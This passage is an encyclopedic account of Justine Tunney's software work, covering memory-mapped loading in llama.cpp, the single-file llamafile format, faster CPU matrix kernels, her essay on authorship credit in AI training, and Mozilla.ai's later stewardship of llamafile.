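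Tunney remains the project's owner and main author. Others, including Venkatasubramanian, have contributed important parts, and volunteers maintain a version for Windows Vista and Windows 7. She accepts no anonymous contributions, and contributors must promise by email to assign her the copyright before she merges their work. This gives her more formal control than Torvalds has over Linux, whose contributors keep their copyright. The ISC licence still lets anyone fork the code. The project had 756 forks on GitHub by June 2026, though most GitHub forks are for proposing changes rather than starting rival projects. A successor would have to understand some two million lines of code and the peculiarities of six operating systems, which few programmers could do at short notice.

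In May 2026 Tunney wrote that she had recently become interested in working on Cosmopolitan again and had been speeding up one of its sorting functions. She also wanted to hire a team to add APE support to every operating system, so that each would recognise the format directly and the shell script at the front of the file would no longer be necessary.

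## llamafile: running language models from a single file

Tunney began working on language models in March 2023, seven months before the third edition of Cosmopolitan. A language model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of them. Most people left inference, which means running a trained model to get output from it, to services such as ChatGPT, which keep the weights on a company's servers. In February 2023, Meta released a family of models called LLaMA, whose weights people could request and run themselves. A month later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, an open-source program for running these models on ordinary computers. He wanted to run a model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization, which rounds the weights so that each takes up about 4 bits instead of 16. In his original description, which Willison quoted, Gerganov warned that he had written the program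 in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

### Mapping the weights into memory

llama.cpp was slow to start. It read the weights from disk and copied them into its own memory. The kernel also keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the file cache, so a computer could end up holding the same weights twice. When memory ran short, the kernel discarded the cached copy, and the next start had to read everything from the disk again.

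Tunney (2023) described the solution in *Edge AI Just Got Faster*, a post published on 5 April. It uses memory mapping, in which the kernel makes a file accessible to a program at a range of memory addresses without loading any data at first. When the program reads one of those addresses, the kernel fetches the matching block of the file, or gives the program direct access to the block if it is already in the cache. Operating systems have long loaded executables this way, and Tunney saw no reason not to do the same with weights.

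The contributors first put memory mapping underneath the existing loading code, but that code still copied everything, so loading time improved by only 18 per cent. To avoid copying, the file needed the same layout on disk as the program used in memory. The two layouts differed because the loader rearranged the weights as it read them, in more than 200,000 small moves for one model. A new file format would mean rewriting the project's conversion tools and making every user convert their files.

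Tunney built a crude prototype to find out whether the change was worth the trouble. She replaced the functions that allocate memory, so that llama.cpp stored everything it built while loading in one large mapped file. On the next start, the program reused the contents of that file and skipped the loading. In the note attached to this code, *Implement prototype for instant mmap() loading*, she reported that her $1,000 computer could start a 12 GB model and produce one token, a word or part of a word, in a second. She called the code an "abomination" and discarded it after using it to make her case.

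Several people wrote the permanent version. A contributor known as Slaren noticed that the smallest LLaMA model, with seven billion weights, needed no new format, and wrote the first mapping code that the project adopted. Another, oKatanaaa, contributed most to the Windows equivalent. Tunney changed the file format for the larger models, which came in several files with tables of weights split across them. Her converter combined the largest model's eight 4.8 GB files into one 38 GB file.

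Tunney announced that LLaMA now loaded a hundred times faster and used half as much memory. In the note accompanying the new format in llama.cpp, she added that users might be able to load models twice as large and run many copies of the program at once. The hundredfold gain applies when the weights are still in the file cache from an earlier run. The first time the program runs after the computer is switched on, it still has to read them from the disk. Tunney acknowledged that users still had to wait while the model processed their prompt.

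Some users believed that a model with 30 billion weights could now run in less than 6 GB of memory. Howard (2023), a machine-learning researcher who admired Tunney's change, published a thread on 3 April explaining that it could not. Sachan, in *mmap() and the confusion with LLaMa's sparsity*, traced the mistake to htop, a program that displays memory use. It showed 6 GB because it left out the weights in the file cache. People took the low figure to mean that the model used only some of its weights, but it needed all of them, which take up at least 17 GB even at 4 bits each. A computer with less memory has to keep discarding weights and reading them back from the disk, which makes inference very slow.

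Tunney did not repeat the mistake in her post. She gave the model's size as 20 GB, suggested a computer with 32 GB of memory, and noted that models like LLaMA need every block of the file as soon as they start. Memory mapping removed the second copy of the weights but did not make the model smaller.

The change also led to a quarrel over credit. In her post, Tunney called Slaren "the person who added mmap() support", meaning support for memory mapping. She later wrote that she had submitted a change containing both their contributions and had asked the project to merge it in a way that preserved both names. According to her, and this is only her side, Slaren took offence and left her chat server without telling her he was upset. The technical history in her own post supports calling the work joint, and retellings that credit it to her alone are wrong.

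### A model and its program in one file

llama.cpp still required some skill to install. Stephen Hood, in *llamafile*, an article for Mozilla, where he led the open-source AI work, listed what users of such software might have to do: download source code, install many Python packages, find the right version of Nvidia's tools and compile the program. Mozilla was already paying for Tunney's work on Cosmopolitan, and she knew llama.cpp well. She combined the two in about a month, and Mozilla released llamafile on 29 November 2023. Hood and Tunney, in *Introducing llamafile*, explained that it could turn a 4 GB file of weights into a program that ran on six operating systems without installation.

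A llamafile is an APE file that contains llama.cpp, compiled for x86-64 and ARM processors, followed by a ZIP archive that holds the weights. When a user starts the file, llama.cpp opens it a second time as data and maps the weights into memory. This works only if the archive stores the weights uncompressed, since the processor can't calculate with compressed numbers. The weights must also begin at the boundary of a memory block, because some graphics systems, including Apple's, accept mapped data only if it starts there. According to *Technical details*, part of the project's documentation, no existing ZIP tool could position a file this way, so the developers wrote about 500 lines of code to do it. Ordinary ZIP programs can still open the result if they support very large archives.

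The archive also contains a short text file of settings, which at a minimum gives llama.cpp the location of the weights. The example in *Creating llamafiles*, the project's guide, is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Its settings turn memory mapping off, so the weights are copied into memory, which takes little time and memory for so small a model. Since version 0.5, a single command has been able to assemble the whole file.

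Windows cannot run an executable larger than 4 GB, which limits the single-file design. In Tunney's 2023 listing, the smallest LLaMA model took up 3.9 GB at 4 bits per weight, so most larger models are too big to fit in one Windows executable. *llamafile*, the project's introductory page, advises Windows users to download the program without a model and load the weights from a separate file, which means keeping two files instead of one.

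Graphics processors (GPUs) were another difficulty. They do many calculations at once, which suits language models, but programs reach them through shared libraries that differ between systems, while Cosmopolitan builds everything into the program itself. The first llamafiles carried the source code for llama.cpp's GPU support and compiled it on the user's computer at startup, but many Windows users had no suitable compiler. For them, Tunney and other contributors wrote tinyBLAS, a substitute for Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library, and included it already compiled, so that users needed only their usual display driver. According to release notes on GitHub, an early version generated text at 95 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's library. The developers still recommended Nvidia's own tools for the best speed and accuracy, and improved the accuracy of tinyBLAS in version 0.7.

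Mozilla paid for this work for political as well as practical reasons. Hood worried that a handful of companies would dominate AI and that users would have to trust them about who read their conversations and which questions a model would answer. A model on the user's own computer works without an internet connection, and nobody else can read the conversation or change how the model behaves. Hood also argued that open-source AI lets people inspect the technology and so understand it. That is true of llama.cpp, whose code anyone can read, but much less true of the weights, since a user can learn very little about why a model gives a particular answer by reading billions of numbers. Hood acknowledged that people disputed whether models like LLaMA were open source.

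### Faster arithmetic on ordinary processors

Many people who might want a local model don't have a powerful GPU, so llamafile has to run on the computer's main processor, the CPU. In early 2024 Tunney wrote 84 new kernels for llamafile. These are short routines for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the operation that takes up most of a language model's running time.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The processor multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in the column and adds the product to a running total. If it calculates one result at a time, it has to load two numbers for every multiply-add. Tunney's kernels calculate a small block of results together. For a block of 3 rows by 4 columns, each step loads 3 numbers from the first matrix and 4 from the second, then multiplies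 each of the 3 by each of the 4. This gives 12 multiply-adds for 7 loads instead of 24. In general, a block of *m* by *n* results needs *m* + *n* loads for *m* × *n* multiply-adds. Larger blocks save more, until the processor runs out of registers, the few storage places where it can keep running totals without going back to memory.

The method mainly speeds up the reading of prompts. A model can process many tokens of a prompt together and use each weight it loads for all of them, but it writes its answer one token at a time, so it can reuse weights much less. Tunney argued that fast reading mattered in its own right. In *Llamafile*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Hood and Tunney (2024) showed old and new versions summarising an essay by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The new version began its summary while the old one was still far behind. Tunney asked the audience to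 think of llamafile as a "word-crunching machine" more than a chatbot.

The gains varied with the processor and the number format. The release notes for version 0.7 reported that a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, read prompts eight times faster with 16-bit weights. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, the expected gain was tenfold, because llamafile now used instructions that handle more numbers at once. Mozilla's *Llamafile’s progress, four months in* (2024) also reported a tenfold gain over the previous llamafile. The release notes claimed a smaller gain over llama.cpp, of 30 to 500 per cent. Taken literally, that is 1.3 to 6 times the speed, though the upper figure may have been meant as five times.

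Best of AI's *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs* (2024), a summary of Tunney's own post on the work, limits that range to weights stored in 16 bits or in an 8-bit format called Q8_0. It adds that the kernels were twice as fast as Intel's mathematics library on matrices that fit in the processor's nearby cache, which in practice meant prompts of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Tunney wrote the kernels in C++ rather than assembly, the processor's own instructions in readable form. She had set up her text editor to show the resulting assembly at the push of a button, she explained in a passage quoted in Hasnain's *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs* (2024).

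Mozilla offered the kernels to llama.cpp and allowed Tunney to change their licence to match that project's. In her note on the change to llama.cpp, she reported that an Intel Core i9-14900K running Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, processed a 215-token prompt at 52 tokens a second, up from 13. She described the improvement as fivefold, but these figures show a fourfold increase. Some of the increase came from a separate Linux fix that stopped llama.cpp from using the processor's slower cores by default.

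These are the developers' own measurements, but a competing project later confirmed that the code was valuable. The project, ik_llama.cpp, is a fork of llama.cpp whose developer, Iwan Kawrakow, had also contributed to llamafile. Its published comparison, *July 2024* (2024), shows that llama.cpp was at most 25 per cent slower than the fork with three formats that Tunney's kernels covered, and attributes this to her code. The fork was between 1.8 and 4.1 times as fast as llama.cpp with several formats that her kernels did not cover.

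Kawrakow also improved some of the other formats in llamafile. In May 2024, *Llamafile 0.8.5 Delivers Greater Performance* (Larabel, 2024) quoted Tunney as saying that llamafile now ran the K-quants, a popular family of these formats, twice as fast as llama.cpp.

In the 2024 talk, Hood argued that people should not depend so heavily on GPUs, which are expensive and hard to obtain and use a lot of electricity, when CPUs are already everywhere. He compared the AI industry to the web in the 1990s, when one company had come close to controlling how people used it. Tunney's argument for CPUs was that, for the price of a graphics card, she had put 512 GB of memory in her workstation, enough to run the largest open models if she was willing to wait longer for an answer. That works well for summarising documents overnight but poorly for conversation.

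The speed gap between CPUs and GPUs can also be modest. In August 2024 Willison tested whisperfile, a version of llamafile that transcribes speech. On his MacBook, a medium-sized model took 1 minute 49 seconds without the GPU and 1 minute 8 seconds with it.

### Credit for the code that trains AI

Tunney was making language models easier to run, but she was unhappy about how companies trained them. In *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, published in August 2024, she described open source as a gift economy in which programmers gain respect by giving their code away, because people see the author's name at the top of each file and remember who helped them. Respect and attention make it easier to earn a living. She thought this might become the only way to survive once machines could do most other work.

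AI training breaks the exchange if a model learns from the code but doesn't retain who wrote it. Tunney said that when she asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what code she had written, it couldn't name any and described her as a political activist. She complained that it could recall that she had "attended a protest on Wall Street 13 years ago" but nothing she had given away since.

Tunney suspected that AI developers treated authors' names as private information and removed them from the training data, perhaps with tools such as Microsoft's Presidio, which finds and deletes personal details. This would explain what she saw only if developers removed names from code but left them in news articles, since Claude did connect her name with Occupy. A simpler explanation may be that far more had been written about her part in the protests than about her software. Belshaw replied in *The thorny problem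 of authorship in a world of AI* that models described his own work on digital literacy accurately, and suggested that the problem might vary by field.

Tunney also argued that the ISC licence required Claude to remember her. But the licence's rule about copyright notices applies to copies of the software, and a model that has learned from a program does not necessarily contain a copy. Her moral argument does not depend on the licence. She asked readers to imagine that calculus textbooks had survived but Isaac Newton's name had not, and said she might never have taken up programming without role models such as Torvalds.

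She contrasted OpenAI with Google, whose search engine had rewarded people for publishing information by sending them readers. She thought OpenAI wanted to take over the whole economy and leave everyone else living on its handouts. She saw the growing number of website owners asking AI companies not to crawl their sites as a sign of lost trust. She gave little evidence for her account of OpenAI's intentions, but she was right that chatbots, unlike search engines, often don't send readers to the author's page.

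Even so, Tunney did not want AI development to stop. She hoped AI would eventually trace where ideas came from and identify contributors nobody had noticed, so people would no longer need to promote themselves to get credit.

### Mozilla.ai takes over

In autumn 2025 Mozilla.ai adopted llamafile and moved the code to its own GitHub page. The announcement, *llamafile Returns*, said the project needed reworking to use newer features of llama.cpp, and asked former users why they had switched to other tools. It did not mention Tunney. Someone who appears to be Tunney has written on Hacker News about returning to Google, but it is uncertain whether she wrote the comment and what her current job is.

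Mozilla.ai released version 0.10.0 in March 2026, ten months after the previous release. Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* called it the project's most significant overhaul so far. According to *llamafile Reloaded*, the developers started again from a current copy of llama.cpp, made it portable with Cosmopolitan, and then restored llamafile's own features. The new version could run newer models, including ones that can interpret images or call other software, but it still lacked some features of earlier versions. For example, it did not support AMD GPUs, which earlier versions had. It did support Apple and Nvidia GPUs, though Nvidia's had been tested only on Linux. Mozilla.ai kept the old versions available.

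By version 0.10.5, in the summer of 2026, llamafile supported Vulkan, a standard way of using GPUs from different makers, and could run Ternary Bonsai 27B, a model whose 27 billion weights are each −1, 0 or +1. The model takes up about 6 GB, which is still too large to run as a single file on Windows. Older llamafiles could not load it because the copy of llama.cpp inside them did not support its format. Hood and Tunney had promised in 2023 that packing a model with its program would keep it usable "forever". But packing also keeps the program unchanged, so an old llamafile cannot run new kinds of model, and the developers have to keep bringing in newer copies of llama.cpp. *llamafile v0.10.5* reported three such updates in two weeks.

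The main objection to llamafile, based on this dependence, is that it adds little to llama.cpp. In a comment on *Portable LLMs with llamafile*, a May 2024 article on the Linux and free software news site LWN, snajpa (2024) dismissed llamafile as a rebranded fork. snajpa preferred Ollama, another program built around llama.cpp, because it made models easier to use for people new to such software. daroc, an LWN editor, replied that llamafile had a good deal of its own code and sent improvements back to llama.cpp. Another reader, ballombe, thought llamafile mostly supplied ready-made copies of llama.cpp, but considered this useful because producing them can distract a project from its main work.

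The charge of rebranding was unfair in 2024, when llamafile had its own GPU library and processed prompts several times faster than llama.cpp on some computers. But Tunney and Mozilla contributed much of the faster code to llama.cpp, making it available to Ollama and every other program built on llama.cpp. Each contribution gave users less reason to choose llamafile for its speed. By 2026 Mozilla.ai itself described llamafile as a project "whose whole value is packaging."
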